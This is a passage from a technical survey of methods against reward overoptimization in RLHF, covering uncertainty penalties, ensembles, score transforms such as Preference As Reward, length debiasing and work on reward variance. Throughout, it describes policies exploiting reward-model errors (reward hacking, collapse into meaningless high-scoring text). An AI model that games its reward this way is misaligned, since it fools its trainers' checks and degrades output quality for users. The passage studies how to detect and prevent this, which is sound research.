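Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one reward model's final layer. If $e$ is the vector that represents a prompt and response there, the uncertainty is

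$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over every response in the training data and $b$ sets the overall size. $U$ is large when $e$ points in a direction that is rare in the training data. The formula resembles the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*, but that method sums over differences between paired responses. The change matters for a feature that is common in the data but never differs within a pair. The comparisons reveal nothing about its effect on quality, yet $U$ treats it as familiar.

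The simplest use of $U$ is to subtract it from each response's score. Zhang and colleagues prefer AdvPO, which penalizes the policy as a whole. It considers all final-layer weights that are plausible given the data and trains the policy against the ones that make its average reward lowest. If $g$ is the average vector for the policy's responses minus the average for a set of reference responses to the same prompts, the penalty is $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$. Unusual features that point in opposite directions cancel in the average, so this penalty is milder than one applied to each response separately. Features that depend only on the prompt also cancel, which removes the prompt offset.

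They tested both penalties with 7-billion-parameter models trained on human preferences, and compared responses using GPT-4 and human labelling. The remaining comparisons are ties.

| Comparison | Anthropic dialogues: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response, against ordinary PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| AdvPO, against ordinary PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
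| AdvPO, against PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO, against an ensemble with a variance penalty | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |

The third row is the fairest test of the penalty, because AdvPO's reference responses give it information that ordinary PPO lacks. It shows a real but much smaller advantage on TL;DR. The ensemble in the last row had three 3-billion-parameter models, so its poor result may be due as much to weaker reward models as to a worse estimate of uncertainty.

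### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers refine these methods without overturning the earlier results. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) extends the uncertainty penalty by using uncertainty estimates from prompted language models as well as ensembles. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of the implicit rewards of several policies. It first sets a zero point for each prompt by subtracting the average reward of other responses to that prompt in the data. This serves the same purpose as the centering penalty.

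*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose internal representations lie far from those of the starting policy's responses. Such a penalty can discourage unfamiliar forms of reward hacking even when every reward model in an ensemble overrates them, but it penalizes unfamiliar improvements just as heavily.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tracked the disagreement among three reward models while training policies on their mean score. It reports that policies whose earlier training was more cautious led to more disagreement and more reward hacking. The evidence is weak, because there were only three conditions and the measure of hacking divides each reward by its starting value. Reward scores have an arbitrary zero, so this ratio has no stable meaning, and in one run the measure reached about −3 million.

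The theory has advanced further. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common combination rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the members with low scores but pays a KL cost for doing so. The worst case is an effective reward of

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \frac{e^{-r_1/\beta} + e^{-r_2/\beta} + \dots + e^{-r_k/\beta}}{k}.$$

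As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. At $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 0.22 for the response that one member scored 10 and the other four scored 0, while the variance version gives −6, which is below every member's score.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the KL coefficient in policy training, so the variance penalty needs no tuning. This default fits poorly with the experiments. Coste and colleagues used a variance weight of 0.1 in PPO runs with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives a weight of 50. With five members, the exact effective reward is at most $\beta \log 5$ above the minimum score, or 0.16 at $\beta = 0.1$. At common KL coefficients, the effective reward is therefore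 close to the minimum, which the Google team found worse overall than the other rules. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they stress that the formula is useful only if the spread of the scores reflects the true uncertainty.

That condition fails for errors that all members share. If all five score the trick response at 10, the effective reward is 10 at every value of $\beta$. Disagreement measures how much a score depends on chance in a single training run, so it can be low even when every member has a large error.

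## Transforming scores before they reach the policy

Ensembles cannot detect errors that all their members share. Some researchers therefore keep a single reward model and change its scores before the policy receives them. They can apply an increasing function, which keeps the ranking of responses to a prompt but changes how strongly training favours the highest scores. They can also subtract an estimate of a known bias, which can change the ranking.

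### Normalizing and clipping

Early RLHF projects borrowed simple versions of the first option from older reinforcement learning. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested several of them with PPO on a 7-billion-parameter policy. One was to standardize the scores and then clip them:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \bar r}{s},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right),$$

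where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Tight clipping stabilized training for a while, but even with $\delta = 0.3$ the warning signs of collapse kept growing. Rescaling the scores without clipping made little difference. Looser limits led to higher scores late in training, but human evaluators did not find the responses better. Zheng and colleagues recommended loose clipping together with a KL penalty, which they found critical for long runs.

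This formula subtracts one mean for all prompts, so prompt offsets remain and affect which scores get clipped. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 2 and two responses to a prompt score 4 and 6. Both are clipped to 0.3, and the policy cannot learn which is better. If the prompt's offset were 4 points lower, the same responses would get 0 and 0.3.

### The score as a predicted win rate

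*Preference As Reward* (PAR), a method that Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, removes the offset before bounding the score. For each prompt, the developer samples $M$ reference responses from the starting policy and computes

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

The offset appears in both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats one reference, so the average is a predicted win rate against the starting policy. If a response scores 2 and three references score 0, 1 and 3, the terms are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, and the reward is 0.63.

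The scale of the scores still affects the reward. Doubling all four scores raises the reward to 0.66, and multiplying them further brings it closer to two thirds, the share of references that the response scores higher than. *InfAlign* (2024) uses this kind of share, which depends only on the ranking, and then applies a function chosen to suit how the developer will use the policy, such as with best-of-n sampling. It calls the first step reward calibration, although it does not compare any prediction with human choices.

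### Deriving the log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues, whose example of 99% and 99.9% win rates appeared earlier, derive a similar transform from a definition of the goal. Suppose every response is either good or not. The target is the starting policy restricted to good responses, and by Bayes' rule

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y).$$

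Raising the last factor to the power $1/\beta$ lets the developer control its strength. KL-regularized training with a reward $u$ leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{u/\beta}$, so the two match if $u = \log p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. If "good" means that people would prefer the response to a reference response, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

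The slope of this function is the predicted probability that the reference wins. It is close to 1 for responses far below the reference and close to 0 for responses far above it. The same rise in score therefore adds more reward for a weak response than for a strong one. PAR's curve is steepest at the reference, with a slope of 0.25, and flattens on both sides. The table shows what a two-point rise in score adds to each reward when the reference scores 0.

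| Rise in score | Raw reward | PAR with one reference | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| −4 to −2 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.89 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The two transforms treat strong responses similarly but weak ones differently. If a useless answer scores −4 and a dangerous one −6, PAR rewards the useless answer barely more than the dangerous one.

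The log-sigmoid also depends on the reference score the developer chooses. If it is too low, the reward levels off before the policy has improved much, and if it is too high, the transformed score behaves like the raw score. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used the scores of stock refusals such as "I can't answer that".

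"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" trained 220-million-parameter reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and optimized a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO. Policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. Because the policies are compared at equal KL divergence, a change of scale alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The transformed reward also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. Its policies relied less on writing lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which raised the raw score.

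Both parts of the transform were necessary. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as the theory of the KL-regularized optimum predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made results worse, because arbitrary offsets then determined where each prompt's scores fell on the curve.

### Adding rewards for several goals

The log-sigmoid also gives a natural way to combine reward models for different goals. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the transformed rewards, so adding them works like a logical AND.

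In Wang and colleagues' example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties. A second response beats it 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. The raw log-odds sum to 4.39 for each response, so training on that sum rewards both equally. Their probabilities of beating the reference on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45, so with $\beta = 1$ the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

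In the experiments, a response counted as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw scores, in both RLHF and best-of-n. The gain in best-of-n is possible because transforming two rewards before adding them can change which response has the highest total.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) applies a related idea to whole objectives. It multiplies an objective's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ measures how close the objective is to saturation. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.75 to 1 increased average correctness from 0.533 to 0.540 and lowered the average reward for length from 0.923 to 0.899.

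### Tests of Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues ran their main comparison with PPO on the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma2-2B, using about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The reward model had a pairwise accuracy of about 70%, and PAR used ten references per prompt. After each policy had trained on the data once, DeepSeek-V3 compared its responses with the starting policy's on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates below are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench rates two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

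| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM, with five averaged reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
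| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policy trained on raw scores had collapsed. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it wrote impressive-sounding but meaningless phrases about "celestial gardens" and "holographic compass landmarks". Such a policy is easy to beat, so the comparison with min–max rescaling is more informative.

Min–max rescaling and standardization are both linear at any given moment, so at the optimum they differ only in the effective KL coefficient. Yet min–max rescaling did nearly as well as PAR, while standardization collapsed. A likely reason is that min–max rescaling compresses the scores into a range of about 1, while standardization leaves them with a standard deviation of about 1. PAR also shrinks every margin at least fourfold. All methods used a KL coefficient of 0.005, so those that shrank the scores more had a stronger effective penalty. With raw scores, raising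 the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Much of PAR's advantage could therefore come from its scale, and a fair test would tune the coefficient separately for each method.

PAR did hold up better in longer training. In a second pass through the data, the win rates of min–max rescaling and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed high. One reference per prompt worked about as well as ten, but a logistic function without a reference did much worse.

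Further tests used Anthropic's helpfulness data and four language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Under PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking on three of them, and the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero. PAR prevented these failures. On the fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, neither reward led to collapse and PAR had no clear advantage. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of responses from the Gemma2-2B run with PAR. One preferred the trained policy in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the automated judge's 68.5%.

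PAR's benefit was smaller with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which standardizes rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81).

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward and that GRPO doesn't use. Very large rewards make the critic's task harder. Fu and colleagues prove that PAR limits the variance of the totals the critic has to predict, but with their PPO settings the limit is a million, which is too high to explain the difference. Their training curves are better evidence, since the critic's loss was visibly more stable with PAR.

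Another possible explanation is that standardization undoes most of the flattening. If three responses score 4, 5 and 6 against a reference of 0, PAR maps them to 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. Standardizing within the group turns these into −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, close to the −1.22, 0 and 1.22 that the raw scores would give.

PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint in each run. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

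### What flattening high scores costs

PAR and the log-sigmoid keep the ranking of responses to a prompt, so they change policy training but not best-of-n. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference score of 0, raw scores multiply the odds of a response scoring 6 over one scoring 4 by 7.4, compared with only 1.02 under PAR.

Flattening high scores does little harm if the higher score is an error. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the predicted win rate followed the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of 1.4, and became unreliable above that. But if the response that scores 6 really is much better, the policy gets almost no extra reward for producing it. A developer can restore some of that extra reward by choosing stronger reference responses. Flattening also reduces the reward variance, which can slow training.

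A bounded reward still needs an adequate KL penalty. Suppose a bad response uses the earlier trick to score 10, while a good response scores 3. With a reference score of 0, PAR converts these scores to rewards of 0.99995 and 0.953. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises the odds of the bad response relative to the good one by a factor of 1.6, but at $\beta = 0.005$ the factor is about 13,000. PAR can delay exploitation of such an error by keeping the incentive small at each training step, but at a low coefficient the optimal policy still favours the bad response.

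Researchers disagree on how much flattening is best. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) shows that a hard threshold, set separately for each prompt, is optimal in its theoretical model. It recommends a smooth logistic version in practice because small changes in score near the threshold would otherwise flip the reward. *RLBFF* (2025) instead trains with unflattened log-odds, partly so that different responses to a prompt almost always get different rewards and the policy always has something to learn from.

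### Subtracting the effect of length

To correct an error in the ranking, a developer needs information beyond the score. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use response length. They assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|).$$

To estimate $b$ at a given length, they fit a weighted regression to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. They then subtract the fitted value from the score. Suppose responses of 2,000 characters score 1.5 on average and responses of 800 characters score 0.5. A 2,000-character response that scores 1.8 drops to 0.3, while an 800-character response that scores 1.2 drops to 0.7, so the shorter response now ranks first. The method needs no new labels or training, and it corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one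 processor.

Across 33 Bradley–Terry reward models, the correction raised the RewardBench score by 2.93 points on average. Applying a fixed penalty per character before the correction increased the gain to 3.11 points, while the penalty alone gained 2.18. RewardBench overstates the benefit of such corrections because the shorter response is correct in 60% of its pairs. In fact, the average gain was largest when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias.

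The effect of the fixed penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. The penalty made no difference to Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores run into the hundreds. The researchers measured how much language models' win rates under Eurus changed when those models were told to be brief or verbose. This sensitivity stayed at 37.8% with the penalty but fell to 11.8% with the regression, which estimates the bias in the same units as the scores.

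To test the effect on policies, they trained two language models with direct preference optimization, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to each prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for each combination of policy and reward model.

| Policy and reward model | Before training | Raw scores | Fixed length penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
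| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

This win rate is adjusted for the same bias that the method removes, so results on other tasks are a useful check. Training lowered the average score across eight other benchmarks in every case, by 1.8 to 8.4 points with raw scores and by 0.8 to 5.4 points with the regression.

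The correction can address a preference for length that every member of an ensemble shares. But the developer must identify the bias in advance and assume that true quality does not depend on length. That assumption fails if, for example, many prompts ask for short answers. The regression also pools responses to different prompts, so differences in prompt offsets can appear as an effect of length. If mathematics questions have low offsets and long answers, the fitted curve will show scores falling with length, and the correction will favour longer answers to every kind of question.

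### Adjusting scores to Chatbot Arena ratings

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models overrate responses from certain language models, especially ones that had gone through preference training. For example, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO sometimes scored higher than models that Chatbot Arena users clearly preferred. The paper's approach does not require identifying the feature that causes this bias.

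The gap between two language models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena implies a win rate $P$. CHARM looks for a single offset $\Delta$ that makes the reward model's average prediction match it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(s_i^{O} + \Delta - s_i^{R}\big) \approx P,$$

where $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$ are the scores of the overrated model's and the reference model's responses to prompt $i$. If the ratings imply a win rate of 40% and every margin is 1.1, the reward model predicts 75% and $\Delta$ is about −1.5. Any pair in which the overrated model leads by less than 1.5 then changes its winner.

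The offset alone cannot improve best-of-n, because it shifts all responses from one language model equally. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts and train the reward model further on the new labels. This training can reduce the weight the reward model gives to features it had overvalued. Bold text appeared 1.24 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones before the adjustment, and 0.87 times as often afterwards.

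CHARM raised the RM-Bench scores of five reward models by an average of 0.74 points, compared with about 0.1 for further training on unadjusted labels. The Skywork model, which had the largest bias, improved from 69.9 to 71.5 overall and from 68.7 to 73.9 on chat. The least biased model got slightly worse. The effect on a policy was small, with CHARM adding about eight passed IFEval prompts compared with the original Skywork scores. Under the strict criterion, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 56.8% of prompts before preference training, 56.2% after training with the original scores and 57.7% after training with CHARM.

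In both methods, "calibration" means removing a known bias, not matching probabilities as it did earlier. The length correction does not check any probability. CHARM matches an average win rate, but a reward model could have the right average for two language models and still be overconfident on most individual pairs. CHARM's target win rate may also be slightly wrong, because the Elo ratings come from Arena users' prompts and the scores come from a different set of prompts.

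## Reward variance and the speed of training: the Princeton results

Transforms such as Preference As Reward shrink the score differences between good responses, and smaller differences change the policy less. A reward model can therefore rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how slow this training can be and tests the analysis on small language models.

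### Variance over one policy's responses

For a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$, the reward variance is

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on the prompt and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses. Expanding the last square gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\bar r^2$, which is twice the variance. Reward variance is thus half the average squared margin between two of the policy's own responses. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while reward variance depends only on its size.

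Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: A is good, B is mediocre and C is bad. Two reward models rank them in the same order and score them over the same range, but model 2 puts B much closer to A than model 1 does.

| | A | B | C | Variance with model 1 | Variance with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from model 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | | |
| Scores from model 2 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | | |
| Strong policy's probabilities | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
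| Weak policy's probabilities | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The strong policy nearly always gives A or B, and model 2 scores these almost the same. The weak policy nearly always gives B or C, which model 2 scores far apart. So which reward model has the higher variance depends on the policy.

### A lower bound on training time

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, make responses more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it. The gradient of the expected score is

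$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

If every likely response has nearly the same score, the first factor is nearly zero and the policy barely changes.

Razin and colleagues turn this into a bound on time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Their first theorem is

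$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{c}{L^2 J^2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum response length, $J$ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights, and $c$ depends on $\gamma$ and the KL coefficient. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

The proof first bounds the gradient by splitting the responses into two groups. Responses that score within a distance $d$ of the average contribute an amount at most proportional to $d$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have a total probability of at most $\text{Var}/d^2$, so their contribution is at most proportional to $\text{Var}/d^2$. Setting $d = \text{Var}^{1/3}$ makes both limits proportional to $\text{Var}^{1/3}$, so the gradient approaches zero as the variance does.

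The second step shows that a gradient that is small at the start cannot grow quickly, because higher derivatives of the objective also vanish. The variance, including the KL penalty's contribution, can grow no faster than a constant times $\text{Var}^{4/3}$, so it stays low for a time proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$. The weights hardly move during that time, and neither the proxy reward nor the true reward can change much.

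The theorem holds for any bounded reward, including the negative of the true reward. Low variance therefore also limits how quickly training can make a policy worse.

The bound is very loose as a numerical forecast. With responses of up to 512 tokens, a target gain of 0.1, a variance of 0.1, $J = 1$ and plain gradient steps at the experiments' learning rate, it is about a tenth of one training step. The theorem shows how low variance can slow training, but it can't be used to predict how long a real run will take.

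### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that is almost always wrong. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by $\gamma$. They also construct a model whose pairwise accuracy is at most $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. Training with this second model achieves the same gain in a time of order $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)$, where $y^+$ is one sufficiently good response.

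The inaccurate model gives $y^+$ a score of 1 and all other responses low scores in the wrong order. Only $y^+$ scores above average, so training moves probability towards it. The accurate model in the proof keeps the right order but puts all the scores close together, which slows training. Multiplying its scores by a large constant would fix this, but the same slowdown can occur when a reward model's large score differences mostly involve responses the policy rarely gives, as with model 2 and the strong policy.

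A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. Suppose one model gives a high score only to the good response $y_1$, and the other only to the good response $y_2$. A policy that often gives $y_1$ but almost never $y_2$ learns quickly from the first model and slowly from the second. The reverse is true of a policy that often gives $y_2$ but almost never $y_1$, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward.

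The three-response example shows both effects. Take model 1's scores as the true rewards $r^*$, and let training adjust a separate parameter for each response. Without a KL penalty, the expected true reward initially rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\big(r^*(y) - \bar r^*\big).$$

The strong policy improves about ten times as fast with model 1 as with model 2. The weak policy improves nearly twice as fast with model 2, even though model 1 gives the true rewards.

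All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The second and third also assume a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable parameter for every response to every prompt. Their guarantees of fast training require a small enough KL coefficient. In practice, training estimates gradients from samples, and a language model shares its weights across responses, so learning one good answer can make similar answers more likely. The guarantees of fast training are also weak for long texts, because any single long response has a tiny probability.

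For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, whatever its variance.

### Experiments with controlled reward models

To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM as the gold reward and relabelled UltraFeedback's comparisons with it. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself. They also made a sixth, artificial model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy-training prompts, which lowered the variance but kept the ranking perfect.

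The Princeton researchers put all the reward models on a common scale before training. They scored 5,000 responses with each model (ten to each of 500 prompts), then subtracted the overall mean and divided by the overall standard deviation. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained it with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

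| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, unchanged | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

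The shrunken ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In roughly the first third of training, one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. The accurate models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

After the first sixth of training, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. The first correlation is partly an effect of scale, because a reward model with wider margins between a policy's responses will usually show a larger gain in its own units for the same change in the policy. The correlation with gold reward doesn't have this problem, but it was much weaker in four variations of the experiment.

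| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance averaged with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

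Each correlation with the gold-reward gain comes from only six reward models, so a value below about 0.81 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. In the last column, accuracy is averaged over both kinds of response. The combined measure did better than variance alone in every row, which makes sense because variance affects how fast the proxy reward rises and accuracy affects how much of that rise carries over to the gold reward.

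The main experiment also can't separate variance from accuracy among the five trained models, because both fall as the share of pairs from the policy falls. Only the artificial model combines high accuracy with low variance, and it is unusual because half its prompts give almost no training signal.

### Four public reward models

A second set of experiments used four released reward models with up to 8 billion parameters and several starting policies. The table gives the gain in gold reward, averaged over three runs.

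| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (RewardBench 90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |

The Tulu model was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B but not for Pythia-2.8B, which the third theorem allows. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but never the largest gain in gold reward. With Pythia-2.8B, the proxy reward rose by 0.583 and the gold reward by only 0.094. RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' responses.

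High reward variance can come from an error in the reward model that training then exploits. Suppose the other scores in the earlier example, where a trick earns a bad response a score of 10, have a variance of 2. If one response in 1,000 contains the trick, it adds about 5% to the variance. Once training has made the trick appear in one response in 50, the variance has roughly doubled. A developer who saw only the rising variance could mistake the start of overoptimization for a better training signal.

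Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give another reason why variance alone is an unreliable guide. In a tabular policy, a response's parameter grows at a rate of $\pi(y)(r(y) - \bar r)$, so a common mediocre response can gain probability faster than a rare excellent one. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.30, and the rest have a reward of 0. The mediocre response's parameter initially grows about 12 times as fast as the excellent one's. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of 0, only the excellent response's parameter grows. That error helps the policy find the excellent response but cuts the reward variance from 0.059 to 0.010. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can stall near a mediocre response for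 an arbitrarily long time.

### What normalization removes

Multiplying a reward model's scores by a constant multiplies their variance by the square of that constant, so differences in raw variance between reward models mostly reflect arbitrary units. Razin and colleagues report that multiplying the scores did not change the trends in preliminary experiments, and they warn that it amplifies noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal. Their optimizer, Adam, may also help explain why the trends did not change, since it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of a constant multiplier.

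Their normalization makes the units comparable, but it also makes reward variance depend on prompt offsets. Dividing by the overall standard deviation sets the total variance to 1, so the average reward variance is the share that lies within prompts. ArmoRM's value of 0.256 therefore means that about three quarters of its variance came from differences between prompts. If two reward models have identical margins but one has larger offsets, that model can end up with a lower normalized variance and train the policy with smaller margins. This may explain part of the proxies' early advantage over ArmoRM.

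The last row of the correlation table gives the result for a scheme that avoids this effect during training. The scheme divided each model's scores by the square root of the model's average within-prompt variance, so that all the models had the same average variance. The correlation between the originally measured variance and the gold-reward gain was 0.28 under this scheme and 0.41 under the original one.

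Reward models with the same variance can still differ in usefulness. In the three-response example, multiplying model 2's scores by 2.6 gives it the same variance as model 1 for the strong policy. But the rare response C accounts for most of model 2's variance, so the margin between A and B is still only 0.26, and the true reward initially rises about a quarter as fast as with model 1.

### GRPO's division by the group's spread

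GRPO goes further and normalizes the scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of $n$ responses and gives response $i$ an *advantage* of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}.$$

GRPO then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, even if the scale differs between prompts. Multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts would therefore make almost no difference under GRPO, apart from the effect of the small constant that software usually adds to the denominator. Razin and colleagues did not test this.

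The spacing of the scores can still matter, but less than in the theorems. In the three-response example, 92% of groups of eight from the strong policy don't include C. For those groups, the two reward models produce the same advantages, because the division gives the same result for a gap of 0.1 between A and B as for a gap of 1. With only two responses per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the score difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Training then depends on whether the reward model ranks the policy's own responses correctly.

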